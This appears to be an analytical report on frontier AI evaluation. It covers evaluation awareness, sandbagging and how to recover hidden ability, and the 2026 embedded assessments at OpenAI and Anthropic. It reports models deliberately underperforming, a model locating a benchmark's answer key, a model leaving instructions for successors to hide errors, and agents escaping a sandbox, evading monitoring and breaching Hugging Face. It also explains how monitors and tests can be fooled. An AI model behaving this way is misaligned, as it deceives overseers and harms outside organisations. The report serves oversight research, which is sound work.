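Part of that gap arises because OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a job that takes them 16 minutes might take one of METR's contractors much longer. Naam cites estimates that this difference could be as much as tenfold, which would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. His benchmark figure is also extrapolated from general capability scores, not measured directly. The rest of the gap is plausible enough, given METR's finding that agents do worse on messy tasks.

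An agent's success depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them and 25% that involved writing the code that runs finished models. An official who wants to know whether AI can take over one of these jobs needs the success rate for that job, because the average across all three would rise if researchers simply included more monitoring tasks.

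## What a test cannot show when the model recognises it or holds back

A model that breaks into a simulated hospital network in three of ten attempts has some ability to do so. Fifty-nine failures in a row would rule out a success rate above 5% with 95% confidence, but only if the model tried each time and had tools and instructions good enough to show its ability.

### A lower bound but no upper bound

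Evaluators usually blame a model's failures on weak elicitation, because a better prompt or scaffold might have turned them into successes. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues that better elicitation alone cannot solve the problem, because the problem also depends on what the evaluator can notice. A fluent French speaker can pass for a beginner by ignoring distinctions a beginner would miss, but a beginner can't pass for a fluent speaker, because nobody can respond to a difference they don't notice.

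Mahran's example is a judge who reads only the final answer of each worked solution, a digit from 0 to 9. The judge sends a model a solution and accepts any reply with the same answer. One model notices both the answer and whether the reasoning is valid, and another notices only the answer. If the first model ignores the reasoning, the two send identical replies, and the judge can't tell which one can spot flawed reasoning. A third model misreads every 8 as a 3, so it sends the same reply whether the answer is 8 or 3, and is wrong in one of those cases. The test can therefore reveal the third model's weakness, but not the limit of the first model's ability.

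In general, a test of behaviour can show that a model has at least a certain ability, but it can't show that the model has no more than that unless the model cooperates. A judge who also read the reasoning would let a cooperative model show more ability. But if a model that could do better kept ignoring the reasoning, it would fail on the same solutions as a model that couldn't, and this judge couldn't tell them apart either.

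The proof assumes that a reply depends only on the current input, not on earlier questions or uncontrolled randomness. Randomness would weaken the result without overturning it. A model that cannot tell two inputs apart and answers at random passes on both at most one time in four, and repeating each question ten times reduces the chance of passing every time to below one in a million. To expose a weakness, the evaluator must also ask both questions of a pair that the model confuses. Only asking every possible question would guarantee that.

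Mahran proves that a perfect imitation of a weaker model is possible, but not that any real model would attempt it or could carry it out. The model would have to know how the weaker one behaves, and mistakes in the imitation could reveal a difference. The theory also addresses only whether a model can tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a task but doesn't guarantee success. A language model that can copy its prompt can tell all inputs apart, so its failures on hard problems usually come from a lack of skill, which the theory does not describe.

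The result about imitation applies only when evaluators judge an unchanged model by its replies. They can avoid this limit by changing the model, for example through further training. If they don't, an official who says that a model cannot attack a hospital because it failed the tests is assuming that it did not hold back.

### Three causes of one low score

Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of its simulated attacks, below the 25% warning level. The score may be accurate, or one of three problems may have lowered it.

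| Cause | What happens | A sign of it | What the evaluator can try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor elicitation | The model tries but lacks time, tools or clear instructions | Attempts end at a limit, or the model repeats its own work | A better scaffold and a larger budget |
| Evaluation awareness | The model recognises a test and treats the task differently | The score changes when the same task looks less like a test | Matched versions of the task |
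| Sandbagging | The model performs below its true ability | The score jumps after very brief training | Training on correct examples |

The signs overlap, since brief training can also make up for a poor prompt. The causes can also occur separately. A model may recognise a test and still try as hard as usual, so its awareness doesn't lower the score. Or, without recognising a test, it may underperform on every question about dangerous subjects, no matter who asks.

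### How well models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI systems at work for *EvalDetectBench*, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether someone would use the output or score it. The record's suspicion score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They chose the questions separately for each model from a list of 20, because questions that worked well with one model could do little better than chance with another.

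They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Suppose two tests score 0.8 and 0.4, and two real conversations score 0.6 and 0.2. The test scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a question that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC.

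Across 12 models, AUROC for telling tests from real conversations ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the company's older ones. But even a model with an AUROC of about 0.88 might flag 80% of tests correctly and 20% of real conversations by mistake. If it performed worse whenever it flagged a test, its customers would get worse work in a fifth of their conversations, and some of them would probably notice.

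Asking a model directly shows whether it can recognise a test when someone raises the question. Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what it would recognise unprompted, on the untested assumption that it answers honestly. Other evidence comes from models that were not asked. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic looked for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. The signs appeared on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Models less often say that they suspect a test. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of transcripts in one behavioural test.

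Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked whether such measures agree with one another. They studied 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714 on a set of chat records, against 0.819 for people. Much of that score came from recognising the format. The best result fell to 0.622 on data in which both the tests and the real use included benchmark-style and casual wording.

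The study then compared six measures, including recognition of tests, internal signals and sensitivity to rewording. Only one of the 15 possible pairs had a statistically significant correlation. Models that were better at recognising tests were less easily swayed by the framing of harmful requests (a correlation of −0.79). Fifteen unrelated pairs would produce about 0.75 false positives on average at the usual 5% level, but this correlation was far too strong to be one of them. Each comparison covered only 32 to 36 models, so the study could have missed moderate correlations. It does show that a single "awareness score" would mislead officials unless the evaluator explained how they measured it.

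### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark that measures research on the web. In Vishwarupe and colleagues' retelling, the model suspected a test when it noticed that the questions were unusually specific. It then identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it. Recognising the test therefore raised the model's score, whereas sandbagging would have lowered it.

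In a revision to the model's safety document, Anthropic reports finding 11 unintended solutions in a run that used several agents. When it blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, and the total score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The 11 cases include unintended solutions of any kind, so fewer may have involved recognising the test. The incident therefore casts little doubt on the benchmark score, but it shows that the model can identify a test and exploit it.

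### How much behaviour changes

To find out whether recognition changes a model's behaviour, evaluators have to give it the same task under different conditions and compare what it does. Nayan and colleagues gave one model 2,587 matched pairs of requests, identical except that one version presented the task as hypothetical. The model flatly refused 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. Ambiguous answers accounted for nearly all of the 5.8-point difference, and the model clearly complied with the hypothetical versions only 0.1 percentage points more often.

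In a larger experiment, 35 models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it instead stressed that the situation was real. If models simply behaved better when they thought they were being tested, the second message should have raised compliance. It is more likely that both messages made the request look more serious. Some models changed much more than the average, including one whose compliance fell by 44.3 points. The change was significant in 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing.

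Signs of an evaluation can also shift different models' behaviour in opposite directions. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports 32,170 runs with various such signs in the prompts. In one comparison, a sign of evaluation lowered refusals by about 34 percentage points in Claude Opus 4.7 and raised them by 22 in a large Qwen model. Averaging the two would give a drop of six points and hide both effects. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its written reasoning, so an evaluator who relied on that reasoning would have missed the cause.

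Findings differ on whether a model that mentions being tested also behaves differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Knecht and colleagues in which such statements had little effect on behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites others that link them to more refusals and inflated safety scores. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, edited the reasoning directly. Covert behaviour became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested and less common when they added them, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about that work.

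Part of the disagreement may come from differences between models and between the kinds of statement they make about being tested. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that awareness of a test affected safety behaviour differently in different models. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models describe a test in several ways, which have different consequences for behaviour. If so, a single count of all such statements would mix harmless remarks with ones that precede a change in behaviour.

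These experiments measured refusals and covert behaviour, so they don't show how much recognising a test lowers a model's capability score. Refusals can still lower that score, because capability tests usually count them as failures. Testing a version of the model with reduced safeguards, as CAISI often does, reduces this problem.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as a model's result under test conditions minus its result under realistic conditions. An average over both conditions can't reveal it, because a model that succeeds every time in tests and never in real use averages 50%, as does a model that succeeds half the time in both. In the hospital example, a differential of −15 points would mean that a model scoring 20% in the test would succeed 35% of the time on a real network. The test would still correctly show that the model *can* carry out the attack,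 but would wrongly place it below the 25% warning level.

Such doubts have already affected outside reviews. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to say whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals and rated its agreement as "Uncertain". Its main concern was evaluation awareness.

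### Realistic tests and records of real use

One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary work. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicions that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, and that Anthropic called this an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

Nayan and colleagues' experiments suggest that rewording may not be enough to hide a test from a model. Even neutral rewording made 13 of 36 models significantly worse at telling which questions came from a test. After rewording, one model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. But the model's internal activity still differed between test questions and others, and a probe, a simple statistical classifier trained on that activity, could separate them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Some tests, such as competition problems, can't be made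 realistic at all because they exist only as tests.

Evaluators can also start from records of real use. In a method from OpenAI, they take a real conversation, delete the last reply and have the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that the rest of the conversation still carries the style of the model that wrote it, which weakens the method. All six judge models rated records written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, by an average of 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing up to nine messages did not remove such differences. Li and colleagues recommend using records from the same family of models as the one under test. An unreleased model has few records of its own, but evaluators can use those from an earlier version.

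Records of real use are better for measuring what a model usually does than the most it can do. Few customers ask a model to attack a hospital, so even a complete record would contain little evidence of that ability. To measure dangerous capabilities, evaluators still need artificial tasks and a way to check whether the model is holding back.

### Recovering hidden ability

Further training has the best record so far at restoring the performance of models that hold back. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of them to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models. The second team could not do so reliably, although it could question the models, examine their internal activity and retrain them. Changing the prompt did not reliably restore the underperforming models' performance, but training on a single correct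 demonstration consistently restored it fully.

The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This is a bigger problem for judging honesty than for measuring capability. Suppose training on one demonstration raises a model's success rate from 20% to 45%. Whether the training recovered an ability or taught one, 45% is the better estimate of capability, because competent people needed very little effort to reach it.

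The cause still matters to an official deciding whether to trust the model's other low scores. An evaluator could investigate by giving the same training to a second model that also starts at 20% and is known to be trying. If the second model improves just as much, the first model's rise is not evidence of sandbagging. Mahran similarly recommends using honest but weak models as controls, because a detector that treats failure as a sign of concealment will flag every weak model.

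Training has limits as well. It requires correct demonstrations, which may be difficult to produce for tasks beyond current experts. The results also come from models that researchers trained to underperform, and an ability that is missing for another reason might be harder to recover.

Adding random noise to a model's weights can also reveal hidden ability. Noise normally lowers a model's score, but Mahran describes experiments by Tice and colleagues in which it raised the scores of models instructed to underperform, probably because it disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the underlying skill. The improvement was significant in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Noise also raised the scores of two models that researchers had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Evidence is more limited for models that underperform without being instructed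 or trained to. It comes from one model that had information about an incentive to do badly, whose score rose from 66.6% to 100% in two runs of 30 maths problems. On harder tasks the noise may destroy the skill first, so a score that doesn't rise doesn't rule out hidden ability.

### Inspecting reasoning and internal activity

Reading a model's written reasoning is the simplest form of inspection. In another experiment that Mahran discusses, researchers told models to underperform and had a monitor read their reasoning and answers. Among the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor wrongly approved 2–6% when the models did not know about the monitor and 16–36% when they did. The monitor still caught most of these attempts, but an evaluator would need to know which rate applied.

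Researchers can probe a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Heidari and colleagues tested six open models and found internal signals in all of them that distinguished tests from real use, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers would. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no stronger than for a randomly chosen signal. A probe can therefore detect a difference that the model never mentions, but this does not show that the difference affects the model's behaviour.

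Evaluators can test that by changing the model's internal activity and watching the result, a technique called steering. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then steered it until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They knew what difference to look for because they had trained the model to show it. In one of Nayan and colleagues' models, steering raised or lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, depending on the direction, while random changes of the same size had no such effect. Steering can also damage a model's general performance, so evaluators need to check that the model still does ordinary tasks well before they interpret a changed score.

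A model may be recognising a test or holding back even when a probe finds no signal, because the probe may fail to separate two internal states that the model processes differently. Steering, probing and adding noise also require access to the model's weights. For closed models, an outside evaluator has to get that access from the developer or ask the developer's staff to run the checks.

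## Checking a developer's claims from the inside

Even an evaluator who has the weights can examine only the model. Developers also make claims about their own systems and practices, for example that their monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent. To check such claims, outsiders need to see the company's records and working systems and question its staff, and the developer controls access to all of these.

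### Six levels of access

| What the evaluator gets | Claims it can test | Claims it can't test |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What the released model does, or refuses to do, for an ordinary customer | Anything about unreleased models |
| An early version, before release | The developer's scores for that version | That the released model performs the same, or how staff have been using it |
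| A version with safeguards removed | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | That the safeguards work |
| Training checkpoints and data | When an ability or a bad habit appeared, and what training rewarded | What the model did at work inside the company |
| Internal records and live systems | That the developer follows its own procedures and its monitoring works | Anything that nobody recorded or that the developer left out |
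| Staff | Why people made a decision, and what the records omit | Anything staff don't know or are afraid to say |

Outside testers have mostly worked at the first three levels. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of autonomy, deception, hacking and laboratory planning. Simpler tests remain useful even when testers have greater access, because someone who has only the version without safeguards can't tell whether the safeguards on the released version work.

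Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring flags 90% of harmful actions by agents inside the company. Customers can't test that, but an evaluator with access to the live system can plant 200 harmless imitations of harmful actions. If the monitor flags 180 of them, the claim is about right for the actions that reach the monitor. But if a fifth of the agents' activity bypasses the monitor, it flags only 72% of harmful actions (0.9 × 0.8). If staff then follow up three-quarters of the flags, they investigate 54% of harmful actions.

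### Why a test of the final version comes too late

Suppose training ends in January, staff start using the model in February, and outside testers get the final version in May, a month before release. Even if the testers' results are accurate, by May the model will have spent three months writing code and running experiments inside the company, with permissions and monitoring that no outsider has examined.

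METR tried to close this gap for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating developers gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything. It wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report.

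A final test can also miss what happened during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. A developer that notices this behavior will probably train against it. The finished model may then pass every test because the behavior is gone, or because the model has learned to show it less.

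Apollo Research therefore recommends "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine intermediate checkpoints, training tasks, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. A habit that disappeared as soon as staff stopped accidentally rewarding it is more likely to be gone for good than one that disappeared after staff penalised only the cases they noticed. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on who carries them out.

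### The Hugging Face incident

During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them. They evaded OpenAI's monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face gave the first public warning when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) uses the case to show what outsiders miss when they test models only through an external interface.

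Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. It later disclosed three incidents in which models in cybersecurity tests reached the internet through misconfigured environments and got into other organisations' systems. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not notice these incidents at first.

24-ore's *OpenAI vendos gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë* reports that safety researchers, including some at Apollo, have argued that outside evaluators stationed at OpenAI to watch the tests might have prevented the attack. A separate pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, gives this some support. It examined OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers found several new vulnerabilities,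 one of which agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The two groups took only three weeks to find serious gaps that OpenAI had missed, though they might still not have found the ones that mattered in July before the agents did.

### The first embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, define an embedded assessment as one that gives independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically at its offices. The table lists the main cases where enough of the terms are public to compare.

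| Assessment | Scope | Staff and time | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | One person for three weeks | Only some monitoring systems | Public report with redactions |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | Three people, six days on site | No queries to the model involved, no direct access to infrastructure data | Public report |
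| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July–11 August 2026 | Monitoring of internal agents | One person from each | Escorts on site; devices could not leave the premises | Broad summary only; evaluators could not disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; METR may publicly dispute redactions |
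| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months | Agreed models, periods and staff only | Two reports, with limits on the evidence |

METR's March pilot is the best evidence that working inside a company helps. The evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One could cause internal agents' activity to be misclassified and probably escape monitoring. METR called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote evaluator working on a copy of the system might never have found the flaw, because the copy might not have contained it.

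The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was much more rushed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on site and later invited them back twice. According to METR's report on the incident, the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Three people reading all of them in six eight-hour days would have had about seven seconds for each. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and acknowledged that these had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong or missing key details. Passages that people read themselves are therefore better evidence than the report's overall account of the attack.

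After the longer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word that the vulnerabilities, which outsiders had verified, were patched.

### The first phase of OpenAI's programme

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which the model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. That access includes checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring records from that one run. A second assessment, of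 OpenAI's monitoring, is only preliminarily agreed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check alignment late in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It can access only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside neural networks, will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI says its own researchers are the primary audience. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a monitor shouldn't count its work as an outside check on OpenAI's claims.

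### Anthropic's record since September

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

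On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR's team had started. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

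Anthropic withholds model architecture from the evaluators because they may also work for other companies, although it says it will generally try to share details when there is a strong enough reason. This makes some claims harder to check. For example, without knowing how many parameters a model uses for each token, METR would need chip records to check Anthropic's figure for training compute.

Other evaluators have less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

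- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions that they may publicly challenge.
- The third tier, which METR has, adds employee-like access to similar publication rights.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is using first-tier access to check the claims about chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

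Anthropic has therefore carried out much of its commitment, but with one small team. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. He notes that large banks, to which Anthropic compares itself, have whole teams of resident examiners. Redactions are another limit, as they were in METR's later report on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research.

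### Seven decisions to make in advance

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and an evaluator have to settle before an assessment starts. The first is its scope. They concentrate on three areas:

- Whether the developer's monitoring catches misbehaving agents, which evaluators can test with planted actions.
- Whether agents can get around the restrictions on them, which matters because a monitor may notice an escape only after the damage is done.
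- Whether the models are aligned at all, which is harder to establish but bears on how much work the other two safeguards have to do.

They recommend covering all three and later adding others, such as the protection of model weights. A capability monitor would also cover the abilities of unreleased models and the share of research that AI does.

Evaluators can gather information from documents, live systems and staff. Documents are the easiest to share, but the developer can choose which ones to hand over. Access to live systems lets evaluators compare the documents with what happens in practice, and staff can tell them where to look. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have all three, with the same access as employees who do similar work. They also want the developer to grant further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and to explain any refusal to the evaluator.

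An assessment can last for a fixed time, for as long as the questions take to answer, or indefinitely. A fixed period is easiest to budget for, but an evaluator who finds something odd on the last day can't pursue it. A flexible period avoids that problem, but its cost is harder to predict. A permanent team can follow changes and retest repairs, though it also learns more secrets and may grow too friendly with the people it is assessing.

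The timing of visits involves similar trade-offs. Letting the developer choose when to invite evaluators is convenient, but it can pick a quiet month. Regular visits make results easier to compare, and visits after an incident focus effort on a known problem. Unannounced visits are the most disruptive, but the developer can't prepare for them. Suppose evaluators come for three weeks in every 13-week quarter, and a monitor is broken for four weeks at a random time. The chance that the two periods overlap at all is only about 54% ((3 + 4) / 13), and the overlap may last just a day or two. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents. Until that is feasible, they would accept regular reviews of flexible length.

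The terms of engagement cover access, security, independence and legal protection. If the developer and the evaluator agree on them in advance, the developer can't easily narrow access once the evaluator finds something embarrassing, and it knows how the evaluator will protect its secrets.

The sixth decision is what the public learns. A developer may speak most freely if nothing about the review becomes public. Disclosing only that the review took place adds little, but lets legislators ask for the results. A summary can warn people about a weakness without explaining how to exploit it, but only a detailed report lets other experts check the reasoning. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove narrowly defined sensitive information, while the evaluator would keep control of the text and state whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

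An evaluator who finds a serious problem has to know whom to tell. Without a formal procedure, the evaluator can go straight to the engineers responsible, but a busy manager can ignore the warning. A designated senior employee can act the same day, though the problem may be partly that person's fault. A board or similar body is more independent but usually slower. Charnock and colleagues propose starting with the senior employee and taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board. They would add a government body as assessments mature, for especially serious cases in which the company has failed to act. Waiting that long seems unwise if the finding is a dangerous new capability, because hospitals and banks also need the warning and the company's board has no duty to give it to them.

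### Apollo's agreement with OpenAI

The agreement between Apollo and OpenAI shows how these decisions fit together. Its subject is subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions, for example by weakening the controls on its successors. Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
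3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo's first report will cover training incentives, and its second will cover the other claims. Each will explain its methods and limitations, including the questions Apollo could not assess.

The third claim is only as strong as the fourth. Suppose Apollo examines a random 10,000 sessions of internal use and finds no subversion. That would rule out a rate above about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but that rate would still mean 300 attempts in a million sessions. If Apollo's methods would notice only half of all attempts, the limit rises to 0.06%, or 600 attempts. The second claim is vulnerable to evaluation awareness, since a model may behave well because it recognises the test.

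Apollo gets relevant code and data, reinforcement learning records that include the models' reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. Before publication, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding looks bad. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

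The rule on what employees say is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor for two weekends in October. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds there. If the records don't settle the question, Apollo can ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumour and honest mistakes, but readers may never learn what the engineer said.

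Apollo can also speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, although it may suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Charnock and colleagues expect on-site reviewers to hear concerns that employees have not raised with management. An employee who is afraid of management is unlikely to come forward under these rules. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

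### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the first phase falls short. The assessors have very narrow scopes, only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and calls the assessors credible, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling its White House Accord commitments and did not mention the promise.

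OpenAI replies that assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. The company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also points out that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet.

That last point is true, but it doesn't explain the narrow terms, because Anthropic gave METR much broader access a month earlier under the same uncertainty. OpenAI does share some highly sensitive material, including source code and training data. Unlike an employee, though, Apollo needs OpenAI's agreement to follow a lead from one project to another or ask staff about it. The critics are therefore right about the first phase, but later phases could still fulfil the promise.

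The objection to OpenAI vetting team members is weaker. The International Atomic Energy Agency must get a government's consent for each inspector it sends to the country's nuclear sites, partly to protect industrial secrets. Which employees may speak matters more, because it affects what evidence the inspectors can find.

### Developers' fears about secrets and lawsuits

Evaluators inside a company may overhear conversations or see projects unrelated to their task, and they may later take a job with a competitor. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Company-owned devices, escorts and activity logs reduce the risk from what evaluators see or hear by accident, and cooling-off periods reduce the risk from their moving to a competitor. American law already bars some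 senior bank examiners, for one year, from taking paid work with a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with a strong enough restriction on joining competitors, evaluators could in some respects be a smaller risk than employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

The legal risk is harder to remove. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The state's lawyers could want an evaluator's notes on such incidents. While assessments remain voluntary, a company can refuse to let evaluators in because their work may create evidence against it. Contracts can require evaluators to warn the developer of any legal demand,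 where the law permits, and to seek confidential treatment. Even so, Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept the risk.

### Who pays, who can end it and who decides what is secret

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it model access and tokens. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that individuals, philanthropies and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute fund METR. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. To address individual conflicts of interest, Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it.

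Accenture's independence is more questionable. Anthropic will pay for its work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* also describes a letter in which more than 100 AI researchers said that, at a minimum, independent evaluators should not be owned or governed by AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. The arrangement therefore appears to fail the condition on other business. Anthropic has said that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

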